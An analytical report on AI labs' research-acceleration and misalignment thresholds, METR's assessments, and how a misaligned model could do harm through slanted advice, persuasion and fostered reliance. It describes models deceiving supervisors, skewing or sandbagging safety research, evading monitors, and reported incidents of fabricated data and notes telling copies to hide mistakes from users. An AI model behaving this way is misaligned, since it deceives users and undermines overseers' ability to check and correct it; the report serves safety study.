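Anthropic's pace test requires progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

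Google gives no number for its acceleration level. It may judge the level partly from its own progress, because it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It also expects the acceleration to come from models built into researchers' workflows rather than from a model alone. If so, testing a model by itself could miss the acceleration.

A company could be above one of these thresholds and below another. Suppose its models match its research staff at four times what the staff cost, and its progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. It has crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the cost is within a factor of five. Under Google's definitions, it has probably accelerated research but has not automated it, because the costs aren't comparable. Its pace is far below OpenAI's Critical level, and whether it meets the ability test depends on what "superhuman"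 means.

### How a doubling uses up the time

In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year might train with three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of its training grows ninefold. If the pace of progress doubles, the developer makes two years of progress in one, and the effective scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

Suppose researchers discover their models have learned to deceive supervisors, and fixing the problem takes six months. At the normal pace, the effective scale grows threefold in that time. At the doubled pace it grows ninefold, so they have to apply a fix developed on one model to a much more capable one. The table extends the example by assuming that models become dangerous at 27 times today's effective scale.

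| Pace of progress | Growth during a six-month repair | Time until danger | Left after a six-month repair | Left after a 12-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 times | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 times normal | 5 times | 12 months | 6 months | None |
| Double | 9 times | 9 months | 3 months | 3 months too late |
| Five times normal | 243 times | 3.6 months | 2.4 months too late | 8.4 months too late |

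Nobody knows where the danger point is, and a model trained at 81 times the scale isn't 81 times as capable or as dangerous. But the example shows that when research speeds up, the time to spare shrinks faster than the time until danger. Doubling the pace halves the time until danger, but it removes three quarters of the time left after a six-month repair. A developer whose pace rises by only half loses half its time to spare without reaching Anthropic's threshold.

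The example also assumes that AI speeds up everything except the repair. If AI made alignment research twice as fast too, the repair would take three months, and the effective scale would grow threefold in that time, the same as before the speedup. If alignment research became 1.5 times as fast, the effective scale would grow about 4.3-fold during the repair. The danger therefore depends on whether alignment research speeds up as much as other AI research, which none of the companies' definitions includes.

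Safety research will probably speed up less than other AI research, because models have improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a model is aligned. However, models are good at the programming and experiments that make up much of safety research, and developers can devote more of their computing power to it. If a model withheld effort only in safety research, the gap between the two would widen without slowing the progress that the pace test measures.

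### When AI does the checking

Automated research also gives developers reason to worry because models may end up assessing whether models are safe. Anthropic recommends that all developers meet very high standards of evidence at this threshold. It warns that by then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and might be good enough at deception that developers should be suspicious of much of the key evidence.

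OpenAI also worries that its oversight could fall behind. It intends its High level to prompt early investment in safety research, operations and security, so that these are well advanced before a model reaches Critical. But the only safeguard it requires at High is better security.

The pace of AI development is a poor measure of how much of the safety checking AI does. A company could hand all its safety tests to its models without releasing new models any faster, or double its pace while people still designed and interpreted every test. The concern is AI's access to the tests, which a developer could measure directly by recording what share of its safety evidence people have examined themselves.

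### Why doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run on the same computers. They may also try their best ideas first, so later experiments yield less.

Economists often describe this with a formula in which progress depends on several inputs, each with its own weight:

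pace of progress = (researchers' output)ᵃ × (computing power)¹⁻ᵃ

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much researchers' output matters. The results depend heavily on its value:

| Value of a | Effect of doubling researchers' output | Output needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Pace rises 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | Pace rises 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 0.25 | Pace rises 1.2 times | 16 times |

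The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the gain staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. But over the previous year, Anthropic's models had improved only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

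Taken at face value, those two numbers imply that a is about 0.26. They are not really comparable, because the 12-fold estimate comes from informal polls and interviews about the latest model, while the 1.9-fold figure covers a year in which staff mostly had weaker models. Some of the recent gain may also not have shown up in new models yet. Still, the gap is large enough that a developer should not convert its staff's impressions into a rate of progress.

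The share of research that AI leads doesn't convert easily into a speed-up either. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. If that work took no time and staff did the remaining 74% at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up was probably larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The 26% figure is still useful for judging Claude's access, since a model leading a project has many more chances to affect its results than one that answers questions about it.

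### What a pace threshold can miss

The pace of a company's AI research doesn't show whether its models are misaligned. One company might progress at the normal rate with a model that quietly skews its safety experiments, while another doubles its pace with models that do exactly what people ask. Only the second would cross the AI research acceleration threshold. The second has reason to take precautions, because it would have less time to respond if a future model were misaligned, but the first is in more danger now.

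Anthropic wrote in its February Risk Report that rapid automated research could lead to catastrophes started by AI systems if it were combined with dangerous goals. If people remained in control, it could still disrupt the balance of power within and between countries. A threshold based on the pace of research covers both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to know which one it is in.

A more practical objection is that research could become dangerous while only partly automated. In that report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be "very low" and thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. In its May review, METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion on later evidence.

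One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration short of full automation, which matters because the danger begins earlier. In the example above, a company that automates half its research and makes progress 1.5 times as fast has already lost half its spare time. Its models may also have much the same access as they would under full automation, even though people still decide what to work on. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier notice of acceleration.

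Anthropic's pace test partly answers this objection because it does not require full automation. But a July revision shows that the test can still leave out a large speedup from AI. Anthropic considered a case in which AI made research dramatically faster while other causes slowed it by the same amount, so the overall pace stayed constant. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the two effects might continue to cancel out.

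This is the right decision for measuring how much time is left, because a constant pace leaves as much time as before, but the wrong one for detecting when models have enough influence over research to sabotage it. For example, if a developer's spending on computing stopped growing and its models took over most of the research to compensate, the models could have free access throughout the company without the threshold being met. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure, with lighter safeguards.

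### OpenAI's fivefold line

OpenAI's pace test has attracted the most criticism. In May 2026, the LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical level would come too late, that OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has reached it, and that nobody can measure it.

The strongest argument is that the threshold comes too late. OpenAI gives the improvement from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the accelerated time to produce one. Interpreting "several months" as six, the critic estimates that a developer would make about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI had to halt. Six months at five times that pace would produce two and a half years' worth, and progress while speeding up would add more. At one generation every four weeks, six months would also produce about six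 generations of models. In Anthropic's terms, the effective scale of training would have grown 243-fold.

OpenAI could reply that its leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, should come first. The critic thinks this would also come too late to be a useful warning, and points out that OpenAI gives no test for recognising such a model. A model that only matched OpenAI's researchers could still speed up research a great deal if the company ran thousands of copies. Judged by ability alone, that model would reach Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

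The complaint about measurement is also sound. OpenAI doesn't define how much improvement makes a generation or how to tell whether two generations are equally large. The critic cites a research group that tracks AI progress, Epoch AI, which estimated how quickly training algorithms improve. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. With that much uncertainty, several months of fivefold acceleration could be hard to distinguish from a smaller change.

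The complaint that OpenAI certifies itself is now partly out of date, because METR has judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level for self-improvement, though its judgement was not binding on OpenAI. Outside groups had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but OpenAI listed no outside tests for self-improvement in that model's system card.

The critic's proposed replacement is also hard to measure. The post recommends halting when an independent body finds that a model has a 50% time horizon of two months (about 350 working hours), roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The critic expected this to take about two years, with horizons doubling every 3.5 months. METR's three estimates for Sol were 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. Starting from these estimates, at the critic's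 doubling rate, a model would reach the two-month threshold in about 17 months, eight months or little more than one month, respectively.

A precise threshold still has an advantage, since anyone could see whether OpenAI ignored it. But the company would first have to commit to one way of counting, and that choice would shift the date of the halt by more than a year.

### A year of estimates

Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration rose during the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes many of the relevant company documents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) collects others, along with reactions to METR's study. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

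| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| A later Haiku system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's study, November | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |

These figures aren't independent, and they don't all cover the same models or period, so the apparent rise and fall between them means little. They all show that progress sped up considerably. "Less than 2" and "1.97" could both be true of the August report, but readers of the public version would have imagined a figure further below the threshold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

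METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic maintains and uses for its own models. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about two years of progress in one. The interval around this estimate includes Anthropic's threshold. In the earlier example, where the danger point is 27 times away and the repair takes six months, an acceleration of 1.5 times would leave six months to spare, and one of 2.8 times would leave less than two weeks.

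The benchmark trend also depends on which models it includes. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. METR's data included three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. An outsider without access to them could not have made the same estimate.

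Benchmarks may also overstate progress, because they mostly consist of tasks with checkable answers, where models improve fastest. Ramez Naam estimates that the real tasks models complete reliably are a small fraction of the length implied by METR's tests, which is a reason to doubt that all work inside AI companies has sped up as much as the scores suggest. The August report had the opposite problem, since models already passed Anthropic's most concrete tests of research tasks, so those tests couldn't measure further gains.

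Anthropic's threshold requires automation to be a plausible cause of faster progress, so measuring the speedup isn't enough. In August, the company was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come from something other than AI, but believed that its models had since been a key factor in keeping the pace up. By November, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and said the contribution was growing. METR was also confident that the growth in computing power used for training had not sped up. This rules out one obvious alternative, but a company can also hire more people or spend more on experiments, so the share due to AI remains a judgement.

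METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but readers can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that people still controlled the research and that most of the gain came from using models as assistants, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. By thezvi's naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure because it assumes that a trend measured over one year will continue even as the way the work is done changes.

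There is less evidence about the pace of research at OpenAI. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, links to OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents and describes 2026 as the year this work took off there. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Neither measures how much faster research has become, and heavier use of agents could speed it up a little or a lot. OpenAI has judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High level, which concerns how much a model helps researchers.

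### Anthropic declares its threshold met

A threshold based only on observed pace would always be late, because faster progress can be measured only after it happens. METR could not report that Anthropic had made two years of progress in one until that year was over. METR's study shows the same problem on a smaller scale. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's example, the effective scale of training grows about 2.5-fold in 11 weeks, compared with 1.6-fold at the normal pace.

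Anthropic's wording is meant to avoid this, since the company can consider the threshold met if it expects a doubling. In November it did so. Zinner traces the change through three versions of a filing for prospective investors:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
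- On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the final version. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain, and it did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. The two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

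UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on the 2 November version, says that Anthropic did not then expect that it could safely let Claude design and create its next generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control of that work.

This is the best evidence so far that a pace threshold can work before the doubling is certain. Anthropic's policy gave it a reason not to wait for the measurements to settle. But the warning came late, after progress had averaged about 1.9 times the old rate for a year and when METR's interval already included 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic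 had not crossed it by 15 July, although METR found it plausible that it had.

The wording is also only as useful as the forecasts behind it, and people close to the subject had underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the July breach, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Anthropic had relied on similar forecasts in the spring, the option to act on expectations would have made no difference.

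Outsiders can't assess the forecasts that Anthropic did use. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company says were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic's filing did not state which models the forecasts covered, how much acceleration it expected or when. A company can therefore easily declare that it expects a doubling, or, if it is less careful, that it expects none, and others would find either claim hard to verify.

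### What the declaration changes

Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, its policy calls for its planned logging, alignment assessments and outside review, along with ambitious security research. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and promised further reports.

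Anthropic can cross the threshold as a company, but its policy attaches some of the consequences to individual models. It defines a model as "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold. A Risk Report that covers such a model must have an outside review if it is significantly redacted, and Anthropic's commitments to delay also depend on such models. Anthropic has now declared an acceleration without naming a model that caused it, and has said that its newest released model did not reach the threshold. Unless it settles which models count, some of these duties could apply to no model. However, the commitment to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers highly capable models it "will imminently develop".

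*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' capabilities to alignment projects. Amodei said the delay would allow Anthropic to improve its security and "the quality of its alignment", and that no specific incident had prompted it.

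Both measures affect the quantities in the formula at the start of this section. Delaying pretraining slows progress towards the danger point, and moving staff to alignment could shorten the repair. In the example with a doubled pace and a six-month repair, a six-week delay would increase the time to spare from three months to four and a half if it held back all progress. It would probably hold back less, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with further training.

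OpenAI has proposed measuring how capable models are instead of how fast they are improving. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November, suggests basing shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. To go past the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models, which OpenAI says has become harder as they have grown more capable. OpenAI has started publishing its own perplexity figures over time.

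This would come closer to measuring how close danger is, and a developer could check it for each new model without explaining what caused the improvement. Requiring monitorability also addresses whether anyone would notice a misaligned model, which measuring pace does not. But perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, and the critic of OpenAI's fivefold line argues that recent jumps in ability have come mostly from later training, such as learning to reason and use tools. A model could gain those abilities with little change in its perplexity, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests too.

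## Can a misaligned model do serious damage through the people it advises?

Monitoring catches a model most easily when the model does something it shouldn't, such as entering a computer system without permission. A model that only gives advice may never do anything so obvious. Suppose an official asks a model for the case for and against outside inspections of AI companies. The model writes two pages but leaves out the best study in favour, and the official recommends against inspections. The official supplied the authority, while the model used no tools, worked for less than a minute and had access only to the conversation.

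A misaligned model can do serious damage through its advice only if the people who follow that advice are powerful or very numerous.

### Three ways to do harm by advising

A model could slant its advice to decision-makers. Suppose the managers of an AI company decide 40 times a year whether to give a model more access, and wrongly agree 10% of the time. If a model that drafts their briefings raises this to 15%, they make six mistakes a year on average instead of four. It would be hard to blame the briefings, because most of the mistakes would have happened anyway.

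A model could also have a small, consistent bias across millions of conversations. Suppose 50 million people vote in an election, and 15 million of them discuss it with the same model. If the model persuades one in a hundred of those 15 million to switch from one candidate to the other, 150,000 votes move and the margin changes by 300,000, or 0.6% of all votes. Human advisers are biased too, but their biases partly cancel out. If 1,000 newspaper columnists each leaned about 5 points in a random direction, their average lean would be only about 0.16 points. A model that leans 1 point in every conversation still leans 1 point on average. But a changed election would be serious damage only if it made a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by ending government oversight of AI.

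Finally, a model could encourage people to rely on it until they stop checking its work. A reviewer might catch 60% of harmful code changes when she reads them herself, but only 5% when she relies on a model's summary. If she uses the summary for four changes out of five, she misses 84% of harmful changes overall, up from 40%, although the model has become no better at hiding anything. This is a problem for Anthropic's safety argument, which depends heavily on its models being poor at concealment. People also come to rely on good tools without encouragement, so reliance is a sign of misalignment only if the model fosters it against its developer's intentions, for instance by sounding more certain than it should.

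### Why the tests don't register it

Imagine putting the official's adviser through the tests that developers use for autonomy and AI research.

The adviser doesn't need to replicate, because its customers pay for its computers and will keep it running as long as they find it useful.

A misaligned model doesn't need to finish long tasks to do serious damage through its advice. Each piece of advice takes a minute or two, and the model doesn't need to coordinate across conversations because it has the same bias in all of them. Testers also have no answer key for questions such as whether a government should inspect AI companies, so a model could slant its answers to every policy question and still get full marks on software tests.

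A slanted briefing might not affect the results of AI research tests. If the model persuaded managers to skip a safety check, research might go slightly faster, but a measure of pace would show the speed-up but not its cause.

Limiting what a model can do on its own doesn't help much either. OpenAI allows a developer's safety argument to rest on the claim that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but that claim would be true of a model that only gives advice, and such a model could still do damage through the people it advises. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged a similar gap in its pilot report on sabotage. It thought its evidence about Claude Opus 4 was strongly reassuring about harms that require long, reliable work without detection, but less so about harms that "could result from one-off actions", which would include harm from a single piece of bad advice.

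General ability still matters, because people won't take advice from a model that can't follow an argument. The question is how capable a model must be to influence people, and whether models become that capable before they reach the autonomy and AI research acceleration thresholds.

### How persuasive models already are

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. They compared AI models with people who had good reason to be persuasive, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

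In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a policy position, such as one a British party might campaign on. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or a model that argued for the position, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

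The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place.

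| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

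The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. Models wrote almost 300 words per message, compared with about 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

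Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This suggests that people often won't notice when a misaligned model gives them false or selective advice. But the participants were members of the public, and an expert checking advice in her own field would probably do better.

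The models included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, none of which had crossed its developer's threshold for AI research. The headline results pool the models, so they don't show how well the older ones did alone. But models could out-argue champion debaters in text before any of these crossed a research threshold, so those thresholds gave no warning of this ability.

### What the experiments show about misalignment

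The researchers told every model in the experiments which position to argue for and gave it a strategy that had worked in earlier studies. The results therefore measure elicited capability, and don't show whether any model would try to sway people unasked.

Slanted advice might be more or less persuasive than open argument. A participant who can see that her partner is arguing for a position can discount what it says, while an official who asked for a neutral summary has no reason to. But a model can't pile up 37 claims on one side and still look neutral, and the number of claims seemed to be what made the models persuasive. We can't estimate from these experiments how large the effect of slanted advice would be.

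Evidence from ordinary use is more relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that everyday conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views, including a study of chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. Such a shift could come from a bias the model picked up in training, without any goal behind it. The bias would still be misalignment if it steered people in a direction the developer didn't intend, and its effect on an election would be the same with or without a goal. But a bias from training data would probably concern ordinary politics, and to do serious damage it would probably have to concern decisions about AI, weapons or war.

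The experiments didn't test reliance. The researchers raise the worry that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors, but their participants were new to the model and weren't asked to check it. An auditor who has worked with the same model for a year might trust it more than a newcomer would, or might know its weaknesses better.

### Where developers place influence in their frameworks

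Google comes closest to having a threshold for this ability. A model reaches Google's harmful manipulation level if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

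However, Google classes this as a misuse risk, in which somebody uses the model to manipulate others. The safeguards it suggests for misuse include verifying users and moderating accounts, which wouldn't stop a model from slanting its advice to an honest user. Google also requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model to outsiders. Yet its own managers and researchers make some of the decisions that matter most for AI safety, and they would use the model first. Google does assess models for misalignment once they reach its stealth and situational awareness level, and it could consider slanted advice then. But that level depends on whether a model can get around its overseers, and a model could do damage by persuading them instead.

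In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, without specifying which one it failed, and that many of the risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". A slow shift in public opinion probably fails the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, but bad advice that leads a government into a war would meet it. The framework still mentions persuasion within Long-range Autonomy, which counts tricking people as one possible step in a longer operation, but a model that does nothing except persuade would not qualify for that category.

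Fortune reported that, in place of the category, OpenAI would rely on terms of service that restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. Those rules apply to users. For the model's own conduct, OpenAI relies on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI lists human agency among five core values in the 29 October version and expects models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. The Model Spec is useful as a training target, but it can't protect people from a model that has failed to learn it.

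Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain to regulators how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but manipulation is the only one without risk tiers. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than tests beforehand. Monitoring is sensible for a small bias across millions of conversations, which only a large sample would reveal, but it is much less useful for a model that advises a head of government, where one conversation might do the damage.

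Anthropic is the only one of the three to list influence over decisions as a specific danger from a misaligned model. The last of its eight pathways, in METR's wording, is "Decision sabotage within major governments". None of the eight covers a bias that affects the general public. Anthropic's February risk report nevertheless lists sabotage first among its autonomy threats, which is odd because this harm requires so little autonomy.

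METR's pilot study of four AI companies examined rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. A model that advises people runs with both, so METR's conclusion is not evidence about whether the same agents could mislead the staff who decide when to shut them down.

### Would people really be swayed?

There is some support for the objection that people discount advice, especially from a machine. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The participants also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, whereas a busy minister is unlikely to spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The minister's staff may also have used a model to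 write her briefing, so she might not know she is relying on its judgement.

Another objection is that rivals and critics will correct bad advice. Several people with different interests examine most important decisions, and this probably protects against influence better than any test of a model. But the protection works only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three advisers each get 10% of questions wrong. If they work separately, all three are wrong on about one question in a thousand. If they all consult the same model, and it misleads them on 5% of questions, all three are wrong on at least 50 in a thousand. Using models from different companies would help, unless the companies' training methods produce the same bias.

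Persuasive models could also improve public debate. Human campaigns are often misleading, so an accurate model might leave people better informed than the advocacy it replaced. In the experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether models help or harm debate therefore depends largely on how their developers train them.

The most concrete objection is that the effects fade. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the model about Save the Children were no more generous than anyone else when they received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

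This makes lasting mass persuasion from one conversation unlikely. It is less reassuring about decisions people make right away, since a vote or a signed order stands even if the person later changes their mind. People also consult the same assistant repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

### No known case of a model steering decisions

Nobody has publicly shown that a model steered people's decisions towards a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals.

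The closest examples come from six incidents OpenAI disclosed in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that was asked a routine question about earnings in a Californian county. When it couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also found that many copies of the model had left themselves notes with instructions to hide mistakes from the user and, in some cases, to invent missing historical data.

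Anyone who set policy using those figures would have been misled, though nobody had told the models to mislead them. But the invented numbers didn't favour any particular decision. Random errors do some damage but partly cancel out, whereas a model with an aim would push in the same direction every time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI also warned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour happens.

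The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an official who receives a slanted summary that reads well has no reason to investigate.

Developers could test for a slant by asking a model for advice on pairs of cases that differ only in whether the outcome affects the model. For example, they might ask whether a company should monitor its AI agents more closely, then ask the same about its accounting software. If the model recommended less monitoring for AI agents, and the difference persisted after testers had allowed for real differences between the products, that would be the first good evidence of self-serving advice. To be reasonably sure of detecting a lean of 5 percentage points, testers would need about 1,600 answers to each version, and for a lean of 1 point about 39,000. Collecting either number is feasible. The harder problem is that a model might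 recognise the test, so developers should also compare its advice on similar cases in records of ordinary use.

Statistics can't settle whether a model is misleading a few powerful users, because nobody could distinguish a 15% error rate from a 10% one with only 40 decisions a year. The most convincing evidence would be written reasoning in which the model considers how to sway the person it is advising, or an earlier draft containing evidence that the model removed without a good reason.

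Reliance is easier to measure. Every few months, a company could put known errors into the summaries its reviewers receive and record how many they catch. If the catch rate fell while the models improved, oversight would be weakening, whether or not any model intended it.

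## Thresholds based on use, early warning levels and regular risk reports

Developers now offer several alternatives to a single test of autonomy or research skill. One is Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which depends on how people use a model, including how much they rely on it, as well as what it can do. A company could learn how heavily its reviewers rely on a model by tracking how many planted errors they catch.

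A single test can come too late, trigger requirements for a harmless model, or measure something with little to do with the damage a model could do. The newer designs reduce these errors, but most also leave more to the developer's judgement.

### Anthropic's threshold for heavy use

A model reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has what Anthropic calls "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals autonomously and for subterfuge. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could do serious damage through sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that major AI companies use extensively in their own work, and perhaps later to models used inside governments.

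Moderate ability falls far short of replacing a research staff, so this threshold should come earlier than the one for automated research. It also accounts for what a model can access. Suppose a company uses one model in 20 places, and only three involve training code, security systems or safety tests. A capability threshold would require safeguards for all 20 uses or none, while a threshold based on use could cover just the three. An AI company could exempt fewer uses, because it probably gives its best models sensitive work in many places.

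Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. The table lists what a developer could record for each condition.

| Condition | What a developer could record | How the record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy reliance | Share of the model's work that staff accept without checking it | Staff may check less carefully than they report |
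| Extensive access | Systems that each copy can read or change | Someone may have set the permissions wrongly |
| Moderate autonomy | Long tasks the model finishes without help | Counting cheating as failure lowers the score |
| Moderate subterfuge | How often the model gets past monitors when testers ask it to | The model may fail on purpose |

Errors in the access record matter because a developer that recorded only the access it meant to give would have missed all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

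The threshold also works poorly for models that only give advice. An official may rely heavily on such a model, but it has little access to anything except what she types, so it could do harm through her decisions without ever meeting the access condition.

### The argument Anthropic asks for

At this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not carry out sabotage that does serious damage. Once pointing to the models' limited abilities is no longer enough, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of evidence:

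- The company divides up its systems, restricts its models' access and reviews their code, so that no model has too many opportunities for sabotage.
- Tests show that the models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices.
- The company monitors or restricts what its models do internally.
- The models show no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users.

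Most of this evidence concerns the company's precautions and the models' inclinations, and even the capability tests are about concealment. A developer that made this argument well would therefore have examined what autonomy and research tests leave out.

However, Anthropic recommends this argument to the industry without promising to make it itself. For this threshold, it plans only to describe in its Risk Reports its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk.

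Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It would prefer independent bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about Anthropic's own arguments.

### Google's warning level for stealth

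In April 2026, Google merged misalignment, which it had treated as a separate and exploratory area of risk, with AI research.

Google now responds in two steps. Once a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. Once a model reaches one of the AI research levels, Google must also have a safety case before releasing the model or using it for high-risk work internally.

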